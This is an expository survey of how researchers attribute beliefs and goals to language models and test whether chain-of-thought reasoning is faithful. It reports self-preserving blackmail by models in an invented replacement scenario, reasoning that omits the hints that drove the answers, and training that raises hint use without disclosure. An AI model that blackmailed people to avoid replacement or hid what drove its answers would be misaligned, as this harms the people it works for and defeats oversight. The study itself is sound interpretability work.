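David Lewis posed a wider problem. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines an observer who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and what he would do in other circumstances. The observer has to derive Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings from these facts. Lewis did not intend this as a practical procedure. He wanted to know which principles connect the physical facts to the mental ones, and proposed six:

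| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires what he ought to, given his evidence and training |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does |
| Truthfulness | He and his partners in conversation try to say only what is true, and expect this of each other |
| Generativity | A finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences |
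| Manifestation | His beliefs normally show in what he says, unless he has a reason to hide them |
| Triangle | His beliefs and desires are the same whether he expresses them in his language or we express them in ours |

Lewis's principle of charity allows for honest mistakes. If Karl's evidence would have misled us too, we should expect him to have the mistaken belief. By the same reasoning, an investigator should expect a language model to have outdated beliefs about things that changed after its training data ends.

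Lewis also thought that Davidson's method relied too heavily on speech and too little on beliefs that show in other behaviour. This criticism is useful for studying language models, even though they produce only text. Some of that text is a stated judgement and some is a choice, such as accepting a bet, so an investigator can check whether the two agree.

### From successful prediction to belief

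Daniel Dennett claims that if the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour well, nothing more is needed for its beliefs and desires to be real. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes his statement that such a system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". This view is called interpretationism, and it supports a short argument:

1. If the hypothesis that a system is rational and has certain beliefs and desires explains its behaviour well, the system has those beliefs and desires.
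2. Such a hypothesis explains the behaviour of some language models well.
3. Therefore, those models have beliefs and desires.

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) argue that when a model coins a new name for something and goes on to use it, beliefs, desires and intentions explain this more easily than the details of the model's implementation do. They say that such states explain the behaviour of people well, but not that of apples. Gravity already predicts that an apple will fall, so saying that the apple wants to reach the ground adds nothing to the explanation.

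The first premise is a claim about what belief is, and no experiment on a language model can establish it. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that a model's outputs have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that models cannot plausibly have such intentions. An interpretationist would answer that if intentions explain the outputs well, the model has them. This will not persuade someone who rejects the first premise, however good the explanation is.

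Experiments can test the second premise, which includes the assumption that the model is rational. Stoljar and Zhang argue that language models do not think, because thinkers are mostly rational and models would not be. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, reply that an incorrect inference is still an inference, so an irrational model would still be thinking, but badly.

Their own suggestion is that if models think, they do so only by association, where one thought calls up another without giving a reason for it. This would be awkward for the interpretationist hypothesis, which requires beliefs that give reasons for actions. Gottlieb and colleagues distinguish association from inference by what can change them, since only non-rational interventions can alter an association. On this test, a model that drops a conclusion because it received a good argument against it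 would show some sign of inference.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested part of the second premise. If a model has a degree of belief about a fact, that degree should help predict its responses to many different questions about the fact. So they asked whether a single number between 0 and 1, inferred from some of a model's responses to a case, could predict its other responses to the same case.

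The study used 500 cases from each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile from a US health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify opponents with hidden roles, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, it read about two versions of a social-science experiment and judged which would produce the higher average result.

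For each case, the model responded to 16 prompts:

| Kind of response | Prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 | Estimate the probability that this patient has the disease |
| Ordered judgement | 2 | Choose an answer between "very unlikely" and "very likely" |
| Plain decision | 1 | Decide whether to screen this patient |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 20 percent |
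| Bet | 4 | Accept or decline a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if not |
| Decision with costs | 4 | Decide whether to screen if missing a case costs 4 times as much as screening a healthy patient |

The last three examples should all lead to the same choice. A bet that gains *r* points with probability *p* and otherwise loses 1 is worth taking, on average, if *p* × *r* is greater than 1 − *p*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1). When *r* is 4, this threshold is 20 percent. Smolin and Wilder used thresholds of 5, 10, 20 and 33.3 percent and matched each to a bet and a pair of costs, so they could tell whether a model was responding to the stakes or to the way the prompt described them.

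Their formula connects the inferred number *z* to the chance that the model acts, for example by screening the patient:

logit Pr(act) = *α* + *β* logit(*z*)

Here logit(*z*) is the log-odds of *z*. The value of *z* depends on the case, and *α* and *β* depend on the decision prompt. The slope *β* must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes action more likely. Without a restriction like this, *z* could predict almost anything, because a sufficiently complicated function of one number can encode any pattern of behaviour. A separate formula links *z* to the model's stated probability, which equals *z* on average.

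Smolin and Wilder fitted these formulas on one set of cases and tested them on another. For each test case, they inferred *z* from the three probability and ordered judgements and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. Their main measure of success was how often the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly, which would be 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

The most capable of the nine models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60 to 90 percent of the variance in their responses. Less capable models scored much lower. Their chance of acting still rose with *z*, but weakly and noisily, while the most capable models acted almost as if *z* had to pass a fixed threshold. Adding a second number for each case, or allowing more flexible curves, barely changed the predictions. This is evidence against the models' responses depending on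 two separate quantities, such as a belief and a general tendency to say yes that varied from case to case.

For the best models, the answer to the single question about probability gave over 90 percent of the predictive performance of all the other responses combined. An investigator can therefore often just ask a strong model for a probability, but may need many kinds of response to estimate *z* for a weak one. The result also supports tests of lying such as MASK, which assume that a model has beliefs an investigator can elicit and compare with its statements.

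### Transfer to new framings

A harder test is to predict the model's response to a type of prompt that was not used to fit the formula. For this, Smolin and Wilder used a version that includes the threshold *τ* implied by the prompt:

logit Pr(act) = *α* + *β* [logit(*z*) − logit(*τ*)]

Suppose a model's belief is 0.6, its slope is 2, and *α* is zero, meaning that it has no bias toward or against acting. The odds that correspond to 0.6 are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A threshold of 1/3 corresponds to odds of 0.5, so the belief exceeds it by a factor of 3. The slope of 2 squares this factor, which gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of acting, or a chance of 0.90. A threshold of 3/4 corresponds to odds of 3. The belief is now only half the threshold in odds, squaring gives 0.25, and the chance of acting is 0.25/1.25, or 0.20. (The highest threshold in the experiments was 1/3, so the second prediction goes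 beyond what they tested.)

A larger slope makes the model more decisive. With a slope of 10, the same belief would lead to action almost every time at the lower threshold and about one time in a thousand at the higher one.

Smolin and Wilder fitted this version on two of the three framings (thresholds, bets and costs) and predicted the responses to the third. They also fitted it on two domains and predicted the responses in the third, and combined the two tests. For the most capable models, the predictions still ranked responses almost perfectly and captured roughly 60 to 80 percent of the variance. For less capable models, the predictions were much less accurate than when the formula had been fitted to the same kind of prompt.

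This makes it less likely that the formula merely fits each prompt's quirks, but it doesn't show that *z* is a belief. A hospital's risk calculator that computes one score per patient and compares it with a threshold could pass the test on kidney disease, and few people would say that it believes anything. An interpretationist might answer that the calculator handles only one question, whereas the models were also consistent about games and experiments. But all three domains involve single decisions about yes-or-no facts, and people use beliefs for much more than that. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

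The format may also have helped the models. Smolin and Wilder prompted them to reason before answering, so a model could write down an estimate and compare it with the threshold. This can't explain all of the consistency, because the 16 responses came from separate prompts and a model had to reach similar estimates each time. Missing data is also a problem for weaker models. Smolin and Wilder dropped a case if any of a model's 16 answers was unreadable, which removed 37 percent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B but at most 0.6 percent of the cases in any domain for the two GPT-5.6 models.

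### Why goals are harder

In these experiments, the prompt usually included the payoffs. An investigator studying a model's own goals has to infer both those goals and the model's beliefs from the same action.

Suppose acting brings a benefit *B* if some fact is true and a cost *C* if it is false, and that the model's belief in the fact is *p*. On average, it gains by acting if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as:

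[*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [*B* / *C*] > 1

The first bracket depends only on the belief and the second only on the desire, but the choice depends on their product:

| Belief | Odds from the belief | Benefit divided by cost | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

A model that assigns a high probability to kidney disease, and weights a missed case the same as a needless test, can act just like one that assigns a low probability but weights a missed case 3.5 times as heavily as a needless test. If the choice rule has a slope of 2 and no bias, both models could test the patient 69 percent of the time. Repeating the prompt would measure that rate more precisely but would not distinguish the two models.

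An investigator can separate the two by stating the payoffs in the prompt. She lowers the ratio *B*/*C* until the model acts only half the time, which happens when the product is 1. A model with a belief of 0.6 reaches that point at a ratio of 0.67, and one with a belief of 0.3 reaches it at 2.33. Once she knows the belief, she can remove the payoffs from the prompt and observe the model's decisions again. If the model screens half of the patients to whom it gives a 10 percent chance of disease, it is treating a missed case as nine times as bad as a needless test.

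All this assumes that the model uses the payoffs in the prompt. If it still weights missed cases 3.5 times as heavily as the instructions imply, a belief of 0.3 will again look like one of 0.6. The investigator can test for such a weighting with cases where the probability is obvious, such as drawing a red ball from a bag of 100 balls, 60 of which are red. She then has to assume that the model weights payoffs the same way for patients as for coloured balls.

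Smolin and Wilder checked how closely models followed the payoffs by estimating the value of *z* at which each model began to act. The estimate was closest to the instructed threshold for GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they show. Weaker models often required a higher *z* when the same decision was presented as a bet. As Smolin and Wilder point out, this might be a framing effect or risk aversion, and risk aversion is a preference. The comparison also assumes that the models' stated probabilities are sincere, because those probabilities set the scale of *z*.

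Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They describe an agent's behaviour as the product of a goal and a planner, which is whatever turns the goal into actions. If nobody knows how rational the planner is, any behaviour fits many pairs of goal and planner. For example, a model that loses at chess may want to win but play badly, want to lose and be good at losing, or have no goal and make moves out of habit. More games won't settle the question, because habit could explain any record of play.

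Choosing the simplest pair doesn't work either, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed. Any pair that reproduces the behaviour has to contain enough information to specify it, so no pair can be much simpler than a description of the behaviour. The explanation "it has these habits and no goal" adds only a few words to that description, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be, even when the model does have the goal of winning.

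People infer one another's goals every day, but they rely on many assumptions about what human beings want and which mistakes they make. Smolin and Wilder's formula makes similar assumptions, including that *β* is positive, which rules out a model that systematically acts against its interests. Lewis would probably not have taken the ambiguity as final. He wrote that if all the known constraints permitted two perfect interpretations of Karl, this would show that some constraints were still missing. An obvious place for an investigator to look for more constraints is inside the network.

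### Looking for beliefs and goals inside the network

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes to infer a system's beliefs and goals from computational facts. He would start from a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and relevant facts about its environment, whereas Davidson's interpreter started from behaviour and Lewis's from all the physical facts about a person. Nobody has such complete knowledge of a human brain, but an investigator with white-box access can come close to it for a network.

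She would be looking for propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "it is hot outside", and believing it, wanting it and supposing it are different attitudes toward it. Chalmers argues that finding concepts isn't enough, because a network whose features for "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Finding the proposition isn't enough either, because a network that represents a certain group as often being denied loans may be treating this as a fact about the world or as something to bring about.

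His long-term aim is what he calls thought logging, a running record of a system's attitudes. For a system playing chess, the log might list the goal of winning, the judgement (with 80 percent confidence) that moving the queen to a certain square will win, and the resulting goal of making that move. A complete log is probably impossible, because a system that believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it. The log would therefore have to include only the attitudes that are active or important.

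Theories of how mental states get their content mostly appeal to information or to use. A state represents cats by the information criterion if it occurs when cats are present, and by the use criterion if it leads to behaviour directed at cats. Use is especially important for goals. The belief that a war has started and the desire for a war might both become active when a text mentions war, but only the desire should lead the system to choose actions that it expects to cause one.

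Existing methods identify beliefs better than goals. In 2024 Feng and colleagues trained probes to detect names and countries in a model's activations and match them, recovering propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". Training a probe for goals would require examples labelled with the model's real goals, and nobody has such examples. Sparse autoencoders don't need labels, but Chalmers notes that they mostly yield concepts, and it isn't clear that they capture attitudes.

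A fact that researchers have located in a network may still not amount to a belief. In 2022 Meng and colleagues edited the model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Chalmers reports that the edited model's advice to people who wanted to see the tower was to fly to Rome, which suggests a change of belief. But when later researchers gave it the start of a sentence saying that Rome had a tower, with the name left blank, it did not fill in "Eiffel Tower".

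To avoid the objection that AI systems can't have beliefs because they lack minds, Chalmers suggests using a broader notion of attitude that doesn't require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have a goal of 70. An investigator can then predict behaviour without first settling whether the system has a mind. However, a "belief" in this sense may not be enough to make a false statement a lie in the ordinary sense.

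### A table that answers every question

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block raised a well-known objection to the idea that the right behaviour is enough for intelligence. He described a machine that contains a table of every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whatever someone types, the machine finds the conversation so far in its table and prints the next line. It would converse as well as a person, but only by looking up its replies. Such a machine could also pass Smolin and Wilder's tests, including those with new framings, if the people who wrote the table had consistent beliefs.

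One reply is that nobody could build a machine that stores all its responses. There are more possible sequences of just twenty tokens than atoms in the observable universe, and even the sensible conversations are too numerous to store. So if a real network responds consistently to a great many new prompts, it can't have stored all the responses and must be computing them somehow.

The reply doesn't save the first premise of the interpretationist argument, because if belief is nothing more than predictable behaviour, an impossible machine would have beliefs too. An interpretationist can accept this conclusion or add a condition about how the system produces its behaviour, which would make the internal process part of what belief is.

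### The demand for internal representations

Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein, who had criticised early attempts to detect lies with probes, set out such conditions in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). They proposed four requirements for calling something inside a model a representation of belief:

- It is accurate in areas where the model should know the truth.
- It is coherent, so that a high value for a statement goes with a low value for its negation.
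- It is uniform, working in the same way across different subjects.
- The model uses it to produce its outputs.

Smolin and Wilder's results bear on coherence, and to some extent on uniformity, but only for behaviour. The results do not show that any part of the network plays the role of *z*, and Smolin and Wilder leave open whether a belief needs a particular kind of internal state. Their method does give other researchers a specific target, *z*, to look for inside the network. An investigator could train a probe to predict *z* from activations, test whether the same probe works for patients and for games of Werewolf, and then change the activations to see whether the decisions change.

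Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models already meet key conditions of several philosophical theories of representation. If they are right, the demand for internal representations may not count against models. An interpretationist could also point out that people attributed beliefs to one another long before anyone knew about neurons, but the analogy with models is weaker than it looks. People know from their own case and from a shared biology that other people are probably built roughly as they are, and they have no such assurance about a language model.

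### Role play

Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in *Role play with large language models* (2023) that a chat assistant is best understood as playing a character. An actor who says "I poisoned the king" isn't confessing, and a model's apparent beliefs and desires may likewise belong to the character. The comparison is imperfect because an actor also has her own beliefs and desires, and Shanahan and colleagues doubt that a language model has anything comparable.

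They illustrate this with a guessing game. The model says it has thought of an object, and the user asks questions to find out what it is. If the user gives up and asks for the answer several times from the same point, the model may name a different object each time, all of them consistent with its earlier replies. The model had never settled on an object, although its earlier replies were what one would expect of a player who had.

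The interpretationist can reply that role play still needs explaining, because predicting what a character will say requires knowing what the character believes and wants. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, observes that people converse for reasons. For example, they ask questions because they want to know something and think the listener may know it. If such reasons predict a character's replies, the intentional stance works for the character. But the guessing game shows that an investigator can attribute a definite belief too early, and that she should first run the conversation more than once from the same point.

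### Which entity holds the belief

If a model does have beliefs, they might belong to the weights, to a single conversation, or to a persona that the model adopts in many conversations. Which of these is true affects what an investigator can predict. Because the weights are the same in every conversation, a belief that belongs to them should appear in every conversation, while one that developed during a single conversation may be absent from the next.

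Smolin and Wilder tested whether a model's belief about a case is already fixed by its weights or forms as the model reasons in the conversation. For 30 cases in each domain, they had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the case five times without stating a probability. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. If the belief had been fixed before the model began to reason, answers that followed the same reasoning should have been no more alike than answers that followed different reasoning.

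In a second experiment, they collected 20 pieces of reasoning for each case and followed each piece with all 16 prompts. Responses after one piece of reasoning still helped predict responses after a different piece, which suggests that conversations with the same weights tend to share beliefs. Predictions were generally better, and sometimes much better, when both sets of responses followed the same reasoning. A model's beliefs about a case therefore seem to depend partly on its weights and partly on the conversation. These results cover only two models, neither among the strongest, and only questions on which the evidence left room for doubt. A model's answer to "What is the capital of France?" would presumably vary much less.

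They did not compare personas. An investigator could do so by giving the same weights several personas and running all 16 prompts with each. If one value of *z* predicted every persona's responses to a case, she would have little reason to attribute a separate belief to each persona. If each persona needed its own *z*, but that value worked across its conversations, the persona would be the better unit. Such results would identify the most useful unit for prediction, and for an interpretationist that unit is also the one that has the belief.

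Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, later wrote that he had stated the problem of interpreting Karl too individualistically, because Karl belongs to a kind and is not a unique being. For a language model, it isn't obvious what the kind is. It could be all conversations with the same weights, all those with the same persona, or all models that went through similar training. An investigator who reports that "the model believes" something should therefore say which conversations and personas she tested.

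## Using the model's written reasoning as evidence

An investigator who sees only a model's choices must infer its reasons, but most current models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Many researchers treat this text as an explanation of the answer. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used written reasoning presented it as a way to interpret the model.

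Whether the text deserves this trust depends on what the investigator wants to learn from it. Three questions are easy to confuse:

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Did the text cause the answer? | Cut, corrupt or resample the text and see whether the answer changes |
| Does the text mention the factors that mattered? | Add a hint that changes the answer and look for it in the text |
| Can a reader predict the model's behaviour from the text? | Compare the predictions of readers who have the text with those of readers who don't |

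Suppose again that a model switches from B to C because of an expert's hint, but defends C on the merits in its written reasoning and never mentions the expert. That reasoning may still have caused the answer, if the model would have chosen B without those arguments. But it omits the hint's influence, so a reader who relied on it would wrongly expect the model to choose C again when the hint names D.

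### Whether the text caused the answer

In 2023 the usual method was to edit the reasoning and ask for the answer again. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this with a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. They first cut the text off after each sentence and had the model answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer wherever the text is cut, the text probably did not contribute to it. Written reasoning changed the model's answer on more than 60 percent of algebra word problems, but on less than 10 percent of questions in three sets of science problems.

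They also inserted a mistake into the model's written reasoning and let the model continue. In one problem, 30 percent of a population own a television and 24 percent of those owners have at least four. The model had correctly calculated that 7.2 percent of the population have at least four. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in its reasoning, it calculated 6 percent, which was not an option, and chose 4.67 percent, so its answer depended on the written reasoning.

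Replacing the model's written reasoning with rows of dots gave no better accuracy than leaving the reasoning out, so the extra computation alone did not explain the benefit of reasoning. Paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy about the same, which is evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording.

Lanham and colleagues found that larger models relied less on their written reasoning on most tasks. The larger models' explanations were not necessarily worse, because a model that can solve a problem without writing anything will give the same answer when the reasoning is removed. Removing the reasoning therefore partly tests the model's ability, as the title of *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* suggests.

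Truncation also misses sentences that matter only later. A sentence such as "I should check the first digit" contains no result, so a model that has to answer straight after it will probably answer as it would have before. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoid this problem by letting the model finish its reasoning. To measure the importance of sentence *S*ᵢ, they:

1. Keep everything up to and including *S*ᵢ, let the model continue 100 times, and record the answers.
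2. Remove *S*ᵢ, let the model write a replacement and continue, again 100 times.
3. Discard the continuations in which the replacement means much the same as *S*ᵢ.
4. Compare the two distributions of answers.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

importance(*S*ᵢ) = Σₐ *P*(*a*) ln [*P*(*a*) / *Q*(*a*)]

*P*(*a*) is the share of continuations that give answer *a* when a different sentence replaces *S*ᵢ, and *Q*(*a*) is the share when *S*ᵢ stays. Suppose the model answers C in 80 percent of continuations and B in 20 percent when the sentence stays, but gives each answer in 50 percent when it is replaced. The importance is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. The importance is zero if replacing the sentence doesn't change the shares.

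Bogdan and colleagues applied this method to 20 pieces of reasoning, averaging 144 sentences each, about ten hard mathematics problems. Calculations appeared most important when they forced the model to answer immediately, but sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt scored higher when they let it continue. This is probably because once the model has a plan, it will usually produce the necessary calculations even if one version of them is removed.

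Models also tend to restate an idea after an investigator has removed it, so *Thought Branches* resamples repeatedly until the idea stays out of the rest of the text. The paper applies this method to an invented scenario in which four open models sometimes blackmailed an employee who planned to replace them. Their reasoning included sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader would naturally take as the motive. But these sentences disappeared after about one to four resamplings, and their absence made almost no difference to how often the models chose blackmail, whereas sentences that formed a plan had more effect.

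The same paper reports that sentences written by the researchers or copied from other models changed a model's decisions less than sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had generated at that point. A corruption test can therefore show no effect because the inserted text doesn't fit, even if a more natural sentence would have changed the decision.

### When no single step matters

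Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, use a test that takes fewer resources and works with black-box access. They delete one sentence of a model's reasoning at a time and count how often the answer changes. Deleting a sentence changed 0.1 percent of GPT-5.4's answers about whether a film review was positive, and they call such reasoning "decorative". The figure for o4-mini was 88 percent.

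The score can be low even when the model needs its written reasoning, because the remaining sentences can make up for any one that is deleted. Kimi-K2.5 solved 96 percent of a set of mathematics problems with written reasoning and 2 percent without it, yet deleting a single sentence changed only 1.4 percent of its answers. Leave-one-out attribution has the same weakness when either of two parts of a prompt is enough to produce an answer. Basu and Chakraborty use the term "scaffolding" for reasoning that the model needs as a whole but whose individual sentences it can do without. An investigator can distinguish this from decoration, which the model does not need, only by also testing the model with no reasoning.

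Removing all of a model's written reasoning to see how much its answers shift can also mislead. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compares two models, one of which was more faithful by an independent criterion. Removing the reasoning shifted that model's answers less, so a measure based on the size of the shift wrongly ranked it as less faithful than the other.

### The hint test

To check whether a model's written reasoning mentions the factors that affected its answer, an investigator needs to know at least one of those factors. In the hint test, that factor is a hint she adds herself. She gives the model the same question with and without the hint, which favours an option other than the one the model chooses without it, and keeps the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option. The faithfulness rate is the share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the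 hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. They found that suggested answers and other biasing features changed models' outputs, but that the models' explanations did not mention them. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) compared models like these, which had no special training in reasoning, with newer ones that did. When a model switched to an option after being told that a Stanford professor favoured it, DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model.

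The improvement did not extend to every kind of hint. When few-shot examples marked the correct option with a black square, DeepSeek-R1 described the square's influence in 25 percent of cases. When the user replied, "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", and the model changed its answer, almost no model attributed the change to the user in its reasoning. Chen and colleagues, also in 2025, used six kinds of hint and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet described the hint's influence in 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent.

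The rate depends on which switches the investigator attributes to the hint. Suppose the model switches to the hinted option on 300 of 1,000 questions, and its reasoning mentions the hint in 60 of those 300. The rate is 60/300, or 20 percent. But models sometimes change their answers even without a hint. If 50 of the 300 switches would have happened anyway, and the reasoning mentions the hint in none of those 50, the rate among the remaining 250 is 60/250, or 24 percent. If it mentions the hint in ten of the 50, the rate is 50/250, which is 20 percent again.

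She can estimate the 50 by running the plain prompt a second time and counting how many answers change to the option the hint would have named. Chua and Evans found that models changed their answers around 1 to 5 percent of the time without a hint, while the hints they studied usually caused switches 10 to 30 percent of the time. The correction is therefore small for strong hints but can be large for weak ones.

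A high rate of mentioning hints is not enough either, because a model that mentioned every hint, including those it ignored, would score 100 percent, and its mentions would not show which hints had changed its answers. The investigator should also count how often the model mentions hints that had no effect.

### Why published rates differ

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. Among the 10,276 classifiable cases in which a model switched to the hinted option, the share whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

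Some of this range reflects real differences between models, but some of it comes from the measurement. Four published figures for DeepSeek-R1 show how much:

| Measurement | What counts as acknowledging the hint | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | A judge model finds that the reasoning acknowledges the hint | 39% |
| Chua and Evans, professor's hint | The text describes the hint's influence on the answer | 59% |
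| Young, Claude as judge | The text relies on the hint to reach the answer | 74.8% |
| Young, phrase search and three judges | The text contains a listed phrase, or two of the three judges say that it relies on the hint | 94.8% |

The first two figures differ from the others partly because Young's hints were more explicit than those of Chen and colleagues. DeepSeek-R1 may also have changed between the studies. The last two figures, however, come from the same text. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) reports an overall rate across the 12 models of 74.4 percent with the phrase search alone, 82.6 percent when three judges also checked the cases it missed, and 69.7 percent with Claude as the only judge.

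The disagreement was greatest for the professor's hint, where the two main methods gave 97.3 and 53.9 percent. A model may write that the professor favours C and then argue for C on other grounds. The phrase search counts this as faithful because the text mentions the professor, while Claude may not, because the argument doesn't rely on him. The models' ranking also depends on the method. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 by phrase search and judges, but seventh by Claude's judgements.

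Young compared the methods with one another and not with human labels, so his results can't show which is more accurate. The three judges also received at most 4,000 characters of each text, or very roughly 1,000 tokens, while the median length for one model was 3,818 tokens, so they could have missed an acknowledgement in the part that was cut. Young also ran each question only once without a hint, so his cases include some answers that would have changed even without one.

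What an investigator finds also depends on whether they read the reasoning or only the visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports that in 55.4 percent of cases where the model followed the hint, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the visible answer. In another 11.8 percent, they appeared in neither. Young describes the gap between reasoning and answer as suppression, but the gap alone isn't evidence of concealment, because a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

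A model can also acknowledge hints often but score low on tests of whether its written steps affect its answer. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 84.9 percent of Young's cases, but when Basu and Chakraborty deleted single steps, its answers changed only 0.3 percent of the time on film reviews and 10.9 percent on mathematics. The tasks were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable. They don't necessarily conflict either, because a model can mention a hint and still give the same answer when one step is deleted.

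### Whether an omission makes reasoning unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test. They argue that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being false, because no short text can list everything that influenced an answer. When they ran the test on three small models, it classed at least 80 percent of the reasoning as unfaithful in every setting. They then replaced that reasoning with three dots. This changed the answer in over 20 percent of cases in many settings, and in 60 percent in one setting, so some of the reasoning that omitted the hint had still contributed to the answer.

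Their second argument is that a model that omits a hint only because it is summarising should mention the hint in some of its other attempts. For one model, the chance of mentioning the professor's hint at least once in 16 attempts was close to 90 percent. More attempts made little difference when the hints were in metadata or black squares.

This second argument is weaker than the first. If each attempt has a 13 percent chance of mentioning the expert, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is almost 90 percent, whatever the reason for the other omissions. What the model might have written in another transcript also doesn't help an investigator who has only one. Still, the distinction between incomplete and false explanations is useful. Reasoning that argues for C from real facts but omits the expert is incomplete. It would be false if it also included the claim "I reached this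 answer without considering anyone's opinion".

### Predicting behaviour from the text

Researchers call an explanation simulatable if an observer can use it to predict what the model will do. The reasoning often states or implies the answer, so predicting that answer is too easy a test. The investigator should instead have readers predict the model's answer to a changed question. For example, she could show them the reasoning for the original question and ask what the model will answer when the expert names D. If readers who have the reasoning are right 75 percent of the time and readers who see only the questions are right 60 percent of the time, the reasoning raises accuracy by 15 percentage points.

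This test penalises only omissions that lead readers to wrong predictions, so the reasoning need not list everything that influenced the model. But the result depends on the readers and on the changes the investigator thinks of making. For example, readers may predict the model's behaviour perfectly from reasoning that omits the expert, as long as nobody changes the hint.

### How training changes faithfulness

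Developers often train chat models with reward models, which score whole responses. Chua and Evans suggested that this training could make the chat models' reasoning less faithful. Using GPT-4o as a stand-in for a reward model, they found that it preferred responses that followed a hint without mentioning it to responses that acknowledged it. A reward model may penalise "the professor chose B, so I will too" as poor reasoning and reward a confident argument for B instead.

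Many reasoning models learn instead from rewards that depend only on whether the final answer is correct. This removes direct pressure on the written reasoning but does not reward the model for disclosing what it used to reach the answer. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that such training can increase models' use of hints without a matching increase in disclosure. Basu and Chakraborty cite a 2026 study by Han and colleagues in which training on correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy stayed about the same.

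Basu and Chakraborty's results seem to support the opposite conclusion, because the models they class as trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks depended most on individual steps. But xAI had not disclosed how it trained Grok-4, and Basu and Chakraborty put its reasoning mode in the other group because of how it behaved. It therefore can't count as evidence for a link between training and behaviour. The link may still exist, and it would be compatible with less disclosure, because training could make a model depend more on its written steps while teaching it to leave out the hint that suggested them.

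Measuring one model before and after a single change in training gives stronger evidence about the effects of training than comparing finished models. Young compared finished models and found almost no relationship between size and faithfulness. Two models with 32 billion parameters each differed in faithfulness by 24.7 points. He attributes such differences mainly to training, but the models also differ in design and data.

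Developers can also reward faithfulness directly. Basu and Chakraborty describe work by Hase and Potts (2026) that rewards a model for reasoning that lets another model predict the first model's behaviour on changed inputs. Rewarding mentions of hints would be simpler, but Zaman and Srivastava warn that it could teach models to mention hints without making the rest of their reasoning more accurate.

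### When the model cannot do without its reasoning

The hints in these experiments are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that this makes written reasoning look less informative than it is. METR compares this reasoning to a scratchpad. If a task is too hard to do without the scratchpad, the important steps should appear on it.

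To test this, METR gave models mathematics questions that the models had failed in all ten attempts, along with clues to the answers. The answers were whole numbers that a model was unlikely to guess, so a correct answer meant that it had used the clue. Some clues stated the answer, while others took several steps to decipher. METR used a relaxed standard of faithfulness, which reasoning met if it acknowledged the clue or showed every major step in working it out. For example, if the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", a model might claim that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2 and add 7. This counts as faithful because a reader can follow how the model reached 23, even though its account of where the sum came from is false.

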